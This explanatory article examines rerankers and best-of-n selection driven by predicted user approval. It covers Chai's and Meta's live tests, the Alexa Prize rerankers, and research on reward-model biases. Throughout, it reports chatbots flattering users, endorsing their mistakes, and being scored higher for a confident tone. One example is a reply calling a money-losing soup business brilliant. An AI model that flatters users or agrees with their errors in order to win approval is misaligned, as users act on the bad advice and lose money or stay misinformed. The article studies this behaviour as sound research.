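# Rerankers and best-of-n selection scored by models of user approval

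## What does it mean to choose a reply by predicted user approval?

A chatbot can write several replies to the same message, score each one with a second model that predicts how much people will like it, and show the user only the reply with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of replies, and call the component that scores and orders the replies a reranker.

The procedure depends on a language model being able to give different replies to the same prompt. The model writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A different draw early on can change the rest of the reply, so the same prompt may produce a warm reply on one run and a blunt one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. At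 zero, the model always takes the most likely token and the replies come out nearly identical. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots with human preferences (RLHF), mentions values between 0.7 and 1.0 as common when engineers want a varied batch to choose from.

Each reply in the batch is a candidate, and the model that writes the candidates is the base model. "Base" here means only that selection has not yet happened, so the base model may already have been through chat training.

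### Four replies to a business plan

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines best-of-n as drawing n replies independently from the base model, computing a score r(x, y) for each reply y to the prompt x, and returning a reply with the highest score.

Suppose a user wants to put $20,000 of savings into a company that delivers soup to offices. A bowl sells for $9 and costs $11 to make and deliver, and the user expects the gap to close as sales grow. Nothing in the plan lowers the cost per bowl at higher volume, so the company would lose $2,000 a month selling a thousand bowls and $20,000 selling ten thousand. The user asks what the chatbot thinks, and the base model writes four candidate replies. The scores are illustrative.

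| Candidate | What it tells the user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each bowl loses $2, so more sales mean bigger losses; fix the price or the delivery cost before spending anything | 1.1 |
| B | The same correction, with an apology for perhaps having missed something and a hedge in every sentence | 0.4 |
| C | The plan is impressively thorough; costs may deserve some attention later on | 1.9 |
| D | The idea is brilliant, volume will take care of the margin, and now is the time to start | 2.3 |

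The user gets D. The base model wrote all four replies and would occasionally have produced something like D without a reranker. Selection changes only how often such a reply reaches the user. If the system had stopped after generating A and B, the user would have read the correction. The choice depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the choice.

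Real chatbots have written replies like D. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* recounts a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said a gag business selling excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's behaviour in that period to changes in training, not to a reranker, so the case is an example of such a reply but not evidence about best-of-n.

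### What produces the scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It takes in a prompt and a finished reply and outputs one number representing how much people prefer that reply, whereas an ordinary language model outputs probabilities for the next token.

A judge is a language model prompted to rate a reply or to pick the better of two. It needs no special training, and its instructions can spell out in plain words what to look for. Whether judges or reward models score replies better is unsettled. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower than reward models on tests of reward modelling. On *RMB*, a benchmark by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o acting as a judge ranked first overall, although another GPT-4 model had graded the replies used to build the test, which may have helped it. Their results also show that choosing from a batch,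 as a reranker does, is harder than choosing from a pair. On questions of helpfulness, GPT-4o picked the better of two replies 81.5% of the time, but it placed the best reply above all the others in a longer list, where a single mistake counts as a failure, only 63.9% of the time.

A checker tests whether a reply is correct. Unit tests do this for code, proof checkers for mathematics, and answer keys for exam questions. A checker could verify the arithmetic in the soup plan, but not whether office workers want soup. No checker exists for most of what people ask chatbots, so engineers instead use an approval scorer, meaning any reward model or judge whose score predicts a favourable reaction from users or raters.

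Reward models learn from records of past reactions, and the form of the record decides the loss, which is the quantity that training drives down. If a rater has chosen between two replies to the same prompt, engineers normally use the pairwise or Bradley-Terry loss. It takes the probability that reply i beats reply j to be

σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and the loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, D beats A with probability σ(1.2), or about 77%. A rater who picks D adds a loss of 0.26, while a rater who picks A adds 1.46 and so pushes A's score up and D's down.

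If engineers only have data on whether a user reacted favourably to a single reply, they train a yes/no classifier instead. The classifier outputs the probability p that the user will react favourably. The loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log p if the user did and −log(1 − p) if not.

Neither formula has a term for accuracy or for the user's interests. However, engineers can train a Bradley-Terry model on pairs labeled with one answer right and the other wrong, as Lambert notes, and the score will then track correctness. A score's meaning therefore depends on who supplied the labels and what they were reacting to.

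### Who supplies the approval

| Signal | Who gives it | How engineers turn it into a label |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Paid raters, and sometimes users who see two replies at once | The chosen reply beats the other |
| Thumbs up or down | Users who bother to click | Up is yes, down is no |
| Stars | Users whom the app asks for a rating | Yes at or above a set number of stars |
| Emoji reaction | Users who add one to a reply | A heart is yes, no heart is no |
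| Retry | Users who press the button for a new reply | A replaced reply is no, any other is yes |
| Continued conversation | Every user, by writing again or stopping | Yes if enough further messages follow |
| Return visit | Every user, by coming back on a later day or not | Attaches to the user, not to any one reply |

Users rarely give deliberate signals of approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a yes/no classifier on heart reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot, only about 0.1% of which receive one. Hearts are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, and often come at the end of a conversation that closes warmly. A scorer trained on them therefore learns what a small group of users likes when in a particular mood.

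Data on user behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters. The app asked users for star ratings on 5% of replies, but the length of every conversation also provided labels. In the simplest labelling scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, so the last reply of every conversation counted as unengaging. That may be reasonable for entertainment, but it is perverse for the soup plan, since candidate A might end the chat because the user has gone to redo the sums.

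Companies care most about retention, the share of users who return on, say, the thirtieth day after their first conversation. It is also the hardest signal to use, because a user receives many replies in thirty days and may stay or leave for reasons unrelated to any of them. Han and colleagues warn that such signals are much harder to model than hearts.

Paid raters also often compare replies to a prompt somebody else wrote, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the person who asked. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the replies, because of the risk of sycophancy. The user who wrote the soup plan would like to hear that it is good, which matters much less to a stranger reading the same four replies.

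### Flattery, agreement and confident tone

Sycophancy means endorsing or praising what the user believes, likes or made, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the word more broadly, for seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and tested for several kinds. Chatbots flattered users by giving kinder feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also agreed with users' mistaken claims, abandoning correct answers when the user doubted them and discussing a famous poem under the wrong poet's name because the user had used that name.

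Flattery is hard to measure because praise is often deserved. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) count only the praise beyond what the situation warrants, given the quality of the contribution and what one would expect of that person. Warm congratulations for adding 5 and 5 would suit a child but be excessive for a professor of mathematics. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. The rate varied widely by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. These rates are for single replies with no selection, so on matters of judgment a batch of candidates will often include a flattering one. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste. Two teachers, each with more than thirty years in the classroom, agreed only moderately on which replies went too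 far (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Agreement is easier to identify when there is a fact to compare it with. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts agreement as sycophantic if a model that answers 6 when asked neutrally for 18 − 12 says 5 to a user who believes the answer is 5. If the model also calls the user brilliant, it has flattered them too. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activations in the direction associated with one behaviour, that behaviour became more common and the other hardly changed. Much of the evidence comes from simple sums and facts, but it is a good reason to measure flattery and agreement separately, since a remedy for one may not affect the other. Candidate D flatters the user and endorses their theory about volume, while C flatters them without quite endorsing it.

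Confidence is separate from sycophancy, because a reply can confidently tell the user that they are wrong, as candidate A does. It matters here because raters and reward models both mark down hedged replies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward-model scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with extra words of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human choices showed the same bias against hedging but no preference for added certainty. More recent reward models also show this bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer came with an expression of doubt. The bias against hedging is why candidate B scores below A in the example, although both make the same point. Annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) were also less likely to notice factual mistakes in assertive replies.

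### Serving a reply and making training data

Best-of-n has two uses that are easily confused. One is selecting replies while serving users, as Chai Research did. In one set of its live tests, the system generated four candidates for each user message and sent the one that scored highest. This leaves the base model unchanged, so switching off the reranker restores the old behaviour. However, the system must generate n drafts for every message instead of one. According to Lambert, related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

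Meta's researchers also drew four candidates, but they used the highest-scoring ones to update the model, so users didn't have to wait for the extra drafts. In rejection sampling, a common version of this method, developers draw ten to thirty or more candidates per prompt and train the model on the best of them. The finished model then writes one reply per message, and that reply tends to resemble the candidates that scored well in training.

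In both uses an engineer can search harder by drawing more candidates. That raises the selection strength, which is how far the selected replies have moved from what the base model would have written. If the score were a perfect guide to what helps the user, a harder search could only do good. Sriraman and Block explain that with a learned score, a large n can turn up poor replies that score high. A scorer can also select a poor reply by predicting approval correctly. D may have the top score because users really do like it best, and the user still loses $2 a bowl. The central question is how much more flattery, agreement and confident tone a user gets, if any, when the chatbot picks from forty drafts instead of four.

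## What happened when companies optimized replies for user reactions?

Chai Research and Meta have published live tests of chatbots optimized for their users' reactions. Chai's users talked for longer and came back more often, and Meta's users left more heart reactions. Only Chai's study is direct evidence about reranking, because Chai used its scorer as a reranker and Meta used its scorer in training. But Meta's study has much more detail on how the replies changed.

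### Chai's reranker

The base model in Chai's tests was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had trained it further on novels, because Irvine and colleagues found that ordinary conversation data made it bland. The model is tiny by current standards, and the 2023 study is now mostly interesting for how users responded to the selection. The reward model was even smaller. In many of the tests it was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about one-fiftieth the size of GPT-J.

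Chai collected 50 million partial conversations from its app's logs, each ending with a chatbot reply, and recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user asked for a retry, and the star rating if there was one. The researchers could then train separate scorers on continued conversation, retries and stars without paying anyone to label replies.

When optimizing for continued conversation, they also tried giving unfavourable labels to more than the last reply before a user left. With a cutoff of two, a reply gets a favourable label only if the user sends at least two more messages. This worked better than marking down only the last reply, and larger cutoffs didn't improve results further.

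To test a scorer, Chai randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with the reranker and others to the same chatbot without it, then tracked them for at least twelve hours. The main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sent in a session. Because the mix of users changed with the time of day and year, the researchers compared only groups tested at the same time, and reported percentage differences. Scorers that beat the previous best went on to a second test, which followed at least 10,000 new users per group for thirty days.

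A few conversations on the app were so long that they made averages unreliable. Of the 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half had ten or fewer messages, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. If a handful of the longest had landed in one group, they could have hidden any effect of the reranker, so the researchers left out every conversation longer than 100 messages. This is a reasonable statistical fix, but it also excludes the conversations where harm from a chatbot that is hard to leave would probably show up first.

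Conversations grew longer when a scorer chose each reply from four candidates. Mean length rose by 50.9% with a scorer trained on 12 million replies labelled by whether the user continued the conversation, and by 20.6% with one trained on the same number labelled by whether the user retried. Training on ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while giving the scorer ten times as many parameters added about 5.

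Adding a reranker also lengthened conversations more than changing the base model did. When Chai switched to Pygmalion, a differently tuned version of GPT-J, conversations became 16.4% longer. Adding a reranker to the original model made them 36.9% longer, and doing both made them 54.3% longer. That is the largest gain in the detailed results, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 70%.

### Eight and sixteen candidates

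Chai also tried larger batches. Going from four candidates to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9% (±1.3 points), and going from four to sixteen lengthened them by 13.6%. The second doubling therefore added about 6.3%, nearly as much as the first.

This is evidence from live users about the effect of the number of drafts, but it covers only conversation length. The scorer had learned to predict whether a conversation would continue, so longer conversations show that the selection worked as intended, but not whether the replies became more flattering, less accurate or simply more fun. To look for over-optimization, Chai would have needed a second measure at each value of n, ideally one the scorer had not been trained on. Retention could have been that measure, but Chai went back to four candidates after this experiment.

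It did so because of cost and delay. Eight candidates take twice as much computation as four. When the researchers added one second of delay, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and two seconds made them 6.1% shorter, which would cancel most of the gain from eight candidates. A company with a faster or cheaper model would have had good reason to use more candidates.

### The label that brought users back

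In the thirty-day test, Chai compared three scorers against the same chatbot without a reranker. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would not ask for a retry, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
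| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day thirty, a 30.3% rise would bring that to about 13. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% may be noise, while the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is less likely to be.

The scorer that lengthened conversations most was therefore the worst of the three at bringing people back. Its effect on length is unsurprising, because a scorer trained on continued conversation has almost the same target as the length measure. But a reply can keep someone typing without making them want to return, for example by ending on a cliffhanger or containing a misunderstanding that the user has to correct. A retry, by contrast, shows that the user rejected a particular reply. Someone who gets fewer such replies might end the conversation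 sooner but still come back the next day.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Retries fell by about 8% in all three groups, so the scorer trained on retries did not reduce them any more than the others did. Something else about its choices must have brought users back, but the study does not identify it. The comparison is still useful because only the label changed, and it shows that "what users like" depended on which user actions the company counted.

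Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A scorer trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Training scorers to predict at least three stars or at least two increased the gain to 9.8% and 8.7%, respectively.

The four-star label probably worked less well than the three-star label because most of the replies that missed it weren't clearly disliked. About 70% of them had received three stars, and the difference between three and four probably reflects the rater's habits as much as the reply, whereas one or two stars means that somebody disliked the reply. Irvine and colleagues likewise concluded that avoiding low-rated replies matters more than seeking out four-star ones. Lopsided ratings are a weaker explanation. A label that most replies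 earn carries little information, but about 95% of rated replies earned at least three stars, and that even more lopsided label worked.

The paper is visibly a draft. The letter X stands in for the improvement from a cutoff of two and for the margin of error at sixteen candidates, and one paragraph still contains a reminder to add a hypothesis. These gaps make some of the main comparisons harder to check but don't overturn them. The bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't measure flattery or accuracy, so Chai's results could have come from characters that endorsed everything the user said or from characters that told gripping stories.

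### Meta's scorer for hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta first looked at which reactions were associated with users staying. Users who hearted a ten-percentage-point higher share of replies on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who already likes a chatbot will both leave hearts and return, so it doesn't show that getting users to leave more hearts would keep them.

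Users leave so few hearts that an ordinary sample would contain almost nothing to learn from. The team therefore built a training set of one million examples, with hearts on 100,000 of the replies. Each example included up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. The scorer was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model.

On 5,000 later conversations, the scorer achieved an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen hearted reply above a randomly chosen unhearted one 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The scores correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10), so the scorer was not just rewarding long replies.

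An AUROC of 0.85 overstates how well the classifier can choose between replies to the same message. Heart reactions cluster in affectionate conversations, so the classifier can score well by recognizing those conversations, regardless of the reply. This doesn't help a reranker, because all its candidates belong to the same conversation.

The researchers ran a side experiment on a related worry, using a public dataset of paired replies from Anthropic. They randomly discarded one reply from each pair and trained a yes/no classifier on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than a model trained on the full pairs. That is encouraging, but because they discarded replies at random, the prompt gave no clue to the label, whereas it gives a strong one in the heart data.

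The scorer was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though accuracy earned hearts at least some of the time. When the researchers read through hearted replies, they found many factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the scorer was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom heart a reply that turns them down, and filtering the training data barely helped.

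However, Meta found that the scorer predicted user reactions well. The team calculated the average score of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none optimized for hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried the versions. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warn that the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. A company that followed this advice would use predicted approval to choose among models as well as among replies.

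### What changed in Meta's replies

Meta then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters. The training method selected among four candidates per prompt and penalized KL divergence to keep the model from drifting too far from where it began. All three versions were also trained against scorers for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

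The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate against baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

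Hearts are so rare that even the larger increase is small in absolute terms. They rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase runs from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many. The aggressive version's 28% increase is much more certain, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

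The scorer's predictions on a fixed set of prompts had risen by about 18% and 33%. Both figures fall within the intervals for the measured change in users' hearts, so there is no clear sign that training had made the scorer's predictions inaccurate.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a clearer measure by converting the gap between two scores into the probability that one reply beats the other. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 gives the baseline reply about a 56% chance of being rated more helpful, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 gives it about a 52% chance. These average losses are modest, and they are based on the scores of a model trained on expert raters' choices. The test did not measure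 whether users were worse off.

Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally went together, while predicted hearts and safety conflicted. They attribute this trade-off to a limit on total optimization, so that the more the training pushed for hearts, the less it could improve anything else.

Most visibly, the optimized models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although average reply length changed by no more than 2%. Heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. A cheerful reply isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it could still tell the owner of the soup business that each bowl loses $2. Meta's researchers did not measure how often their models praised users without reason or agreed with users' mistakes, so the study doesn't show whether either became more common.

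In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart reaction. The optimized models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressively optimized version said goodbye and did so again after each further message.

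Two approval scorers can rate the same reply very differently. The heart scorer rated farewells among the best replies, while Chai's scorer for continued conversation would presumably have rated them among the worst, since users rarely write back after a farewell. Neither rating depended on whether the user still needed help.

These changes show what this kind of scorer rewards, but not how much a reranker choosing among four candidates would have changed the replies. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate version, which had no repetitive goodbyes.

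### Rerankers before Chai

Selecting replies by predicted user reaction is older than the current generation of chatbots. In Amazon's Alexa Prize, university teams built chatbots for owners of Echo speakers, who could rate a conversation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like to speak with that bot again. Many entries consisted of several programs that each proposed a reply, plus a reranker that picked one. The reranker did the same job as in best-of-n selection, although this wasn't strictly best-of-n because the proposals came from different programs. *Conversational AI* (2018), an overview of the 2017 contest, reports that the teams behind Alana and MILABot trained rerankers on user ratings.

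The early results were weak. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Alana team trained a reranker on user ratings. They labelled every reply in a conversation as good if the conversation was rated 4 or 5, and as bad if it was rated 1 or 2. The reranker averaged 3.28 with live users, against 3.26 for a formula the team had written by hand. The team took this as evidence that training on user feedback improves the system, but with 272 conversations in one group and 191 in the other, a difference of 0.02 is indistinguishable from chance.

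The MILABot team trained a model to predict users' ratings from 4,340 rated conversations. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with real ratings. Each rating covered an entire conversation and also depended on things like speech-recognition errors and the user's mood. In the first live test, the reranker trained on these predictions had an average rating of 2.74, while a simple rule that took answers from two fixed programs in order of priority averaged 2.86. Both averages had margins of error of about 0.2, so the reranker may not have been worse than the rule, but the test showed no improvement.

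The best reranker in that test averaged 3.15. It was trained on simulated conversations, with rewards based on paid workers' grades for single replies. Another reranker trained on those grades without the simulation averaged only 2.80, so the grades alone don't explain the best one's success.

Ratings were noisy and scarce, but every conversation has a length, so length was an attractive substitute. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) used it in place of ratings to train a reranker on Alana's data, five years before Chai's study. The paper tested its rerankers on pairs of replies, one that a user had praised and one chosen at random from elsewhere. With equal amounts of data, a reranker trained on ratings picked the praised reply 84.7% of the time and one trained on length 82.4%. Trained on more conversations, the length-based reranker reached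 87%.

Their data also give a reason for caution, since conversation length and rating had a correlation of just 0.11. Longer conversations contained more turns with positive feedback, but also more with negative feedback (correlations of 0.67 and 0.49), so some of the extra talk was evidently people complaining. The MILABot team similarly suspected that, with the reranker that produced its longest conversations, some users may have been repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer.

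Another Alexa Prize entry, Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, generated 20 candidates from a single language model for part of its conversation. The live system usually picked the longest candidate that contained a question. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) later tested a reranker that picked the candidate least likely to provoke a complaint or an attempt to leave. An expert compared its choices with random ones from the same batch in 270 conversations, without knowing which was which. The expert preferred the reranker's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, with no preference in the rest. In this test, selecting by predicted user reaction improved quality as judged by someone other than the user.

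In the same study, user reactions revealed little about mistakes. In a random sample of 100 replies from the live system, 53 contained an error, such as ignoring what the user had said or making an unfounded assumption. Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of those 53. Across conversations, the predictor's scores had no significant correlation with whether a reply contained an error. They depended more on whether the user was already annoyed. Chirpy's errors were often blatant, so a polished reply that is wrong about something the user cannot check would presumably draw even fewer complaints.

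Some records of approval don't favour agreement. Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft trained a family of scorers called DialogRPT on 133 million pairs, most of them pairs of Reddit comments with different numbers of upvotes or replies (*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, 2020). They compared only replies to the same post or comment that were made within an hour of each other, because early comments and comments in popular threads collect more votes regardless of quality.

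Among five sample answers to someone who says they love natural language processing, "Me too!" scored lowest on every measure. An offer of a free textbook had the highest predicted upvotes, and a question about how the technology works had the longest predicted discussion. Words such as "awesome", "nice" and "wow" were associated with fewer replies.

The scorer trained on Reddit votes probably rated empty agreement low because most people who upvote a comment are onlookers, who gain nothing from reading that one person agrees with another. In a private chat, the only person who can react is the one being agreed with. The Reddit results therefore don't show that a scorer trained on the reactions of a chatbot's own users would also rate empty agreement low.

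Gao and colleagues tested DialogRPT on stored data and with paid annotators, but not in a live product. For machine-written replies, the combined vote and reply scores matched annotators' preferences only 62.9% of the time. This rose to 79.2% when the researchers added a scorer for how human a reply sounded. *Proto* (2021) describes a chatbot that used DialogRPT for reranking, but only its human-likeness scorer.

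Amazon's customer service tried a signal closer to whether the user had received help. *Turn-level Dialog Evaluation with Dialog-level Weak Signals* (Wen, 2020) describes a model that reranked the four replies a chatbot suggested to a human agent. A reply's score rose with the predicted probability that the customer would not need to contact customer service again, and with how much the reply helped clarify the problem and what to do about it. In one example, the model moved "Refund issued successfully" above "Sure".

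The small test included 30 cases where the agent had accepted the original top suggestion but the model ranked another higher. The original was better in 7 of these, the model's choice was better in 4, and the two were about equal in the rest. The model's mistakes came from favoring replies that moved towards a solution too early or out of context. It did much better in another 30 cases, but Wen had picked those because the agent's choice matched the model's top suggestion and not the original one. Even the lack of a repeat call is an ambiguous signal, as Wen points out, because the customer may have given up.

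### What current chatbots do

These studies don't establish whether, in 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI or the companion app Replika drafts several replies and shows the one with the highest predicted approval. Chai described a system from 2023, and Meta described a training method from 2025. Lambert's remark that related techniques often run in "Pro" tiers doesn't settle the question either, because a product can generate many candidates and pick one using a checker or a judge instructed to look for errors.

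Users cannot tell from a conversation whether a company uses a reranker, since the base model could have written any reply the reranker selects. They would need either a statement from the company about how many candidates it draws and what data it trained its scorer on, or a large sample of replies to the same prompts with the reranker on and off. Even the companies that published results withheld some figures. Chai reported thirty-day retention only as a change from an unstated baseline, and Meta removed the numbers from its chart of how often users of ten chatbot versions reacted with a heart.

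## Which biases do approval scorers carry, and where do they come from?

Neither Chai nor Meta checked whether its scorer rated replies higher for praising users or agreeing with their mistakes. Researchers can test this without a live product by scoring two replies to the same prompt and comparing the scores. Repeating this over hundreds of pairs shows what a scorer rewards before anyone uses it to select replies or train a model.

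### Agreement

Reward models learn from people's choices, so one place to look for a bias is in the choices themselves. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, funnier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to predict the crowdworker's choice:

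p(A beats B) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i)

Here φ_i is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if both have the same amount. The feature's weight is α_i, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

This simple model, which uses 23 features, predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances.

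The agreement feature, however, also covers agreement that users should get, such as vegetarian recipes for a vegetarian or confirmation for a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved from undeserved agreement by using a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid and to grade how far each reply endorsed it. In hh-rlhf, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. But it was 14.7 points for contested moral claims, so the crowdworkers also favored agreement when the user was not clearly right.

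Sharma and colleagues also tested a trained scorer, the reward model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that heat and temperature are the same thing, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The scorer rated three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued convincingly for the misconception. The sycophantic reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

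The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a bias toward agreement than it seems. With a bare correction, the user learns only that they are wrong, so a scorer that rewards detail would mark it down whether or not it favors agreement. The sycophantic replies also had an advantage because the researchers chose each one from 4,096 drafts using another reward model, without selecting the corrections this way. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but on the hardest items the scorer may have been unable to tell which reply was true. Both figures are close to a worst case, but a reranker with many candidates is likely to find polished sycophantic replies like these.

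To avoid mistaking ignorance for bias, *One Bias After Another* kept only the questions on which each of five open reward models scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. The researchers then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the model favored it.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is right | Sides with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
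| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |

A perfect scorer would have 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favored the user's view about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The AllenAI model almost always favored the user's view when it was right, but also favored mistaken views on most of the questions it had previously got right. Even the best model favored mistaken views on almost a quarter of such questions.

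For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. They measured the reward tilt, which is the average score of the endorsing replies minus that of the correcting ones. The tilt was positive, favouring agreement, on roughly 30–40% of prompts. A positive tilt was slightly more common when the user had challenged the chatbot's first answer ("Are you sure?") than when the user had tentatively suggested a wrong one. The scorers favoured correction on most prompts, so an average over all prompts would hide the bias.

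### Flattery, length, jargon and vagueness

Real replies differ in many ways at once. If a flattering reply is also longer, its high score could come from either feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses counterfactual pairs, two versions of one reply that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature.

They first had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to add the feature, for example by making it more agreeable. Any rewrite also changes the wording in other ways, so comparing this version with the original would be unfair. Instead, they had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites.

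The researchers scored these pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. For 100 pairs per feature, three people also said which version they preferred, and the majority's choice was used. The main measure, skew, is how often a scorer or a majority of people favoured the version with the feature. A second measure, miscalibration, is how often the scorer and the majority disagreed.

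Reward models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people favoured it 33.7% of the time. Reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%, so the models didn't favour jargon overall, but they chose it much more often than people did. They favoured vague replies about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from people's on more than half of those pairs. The people in that test were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge. With only 100 pairs, a ten-point difference between a scorer and people could be due to chance, but the gaps for length and jargon are both about 26 points.

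Some of the reward models' strong preferences matched people's. The models favoured replies formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, and people liked them about as much, though this doesn't show whether the lists helped anyone.

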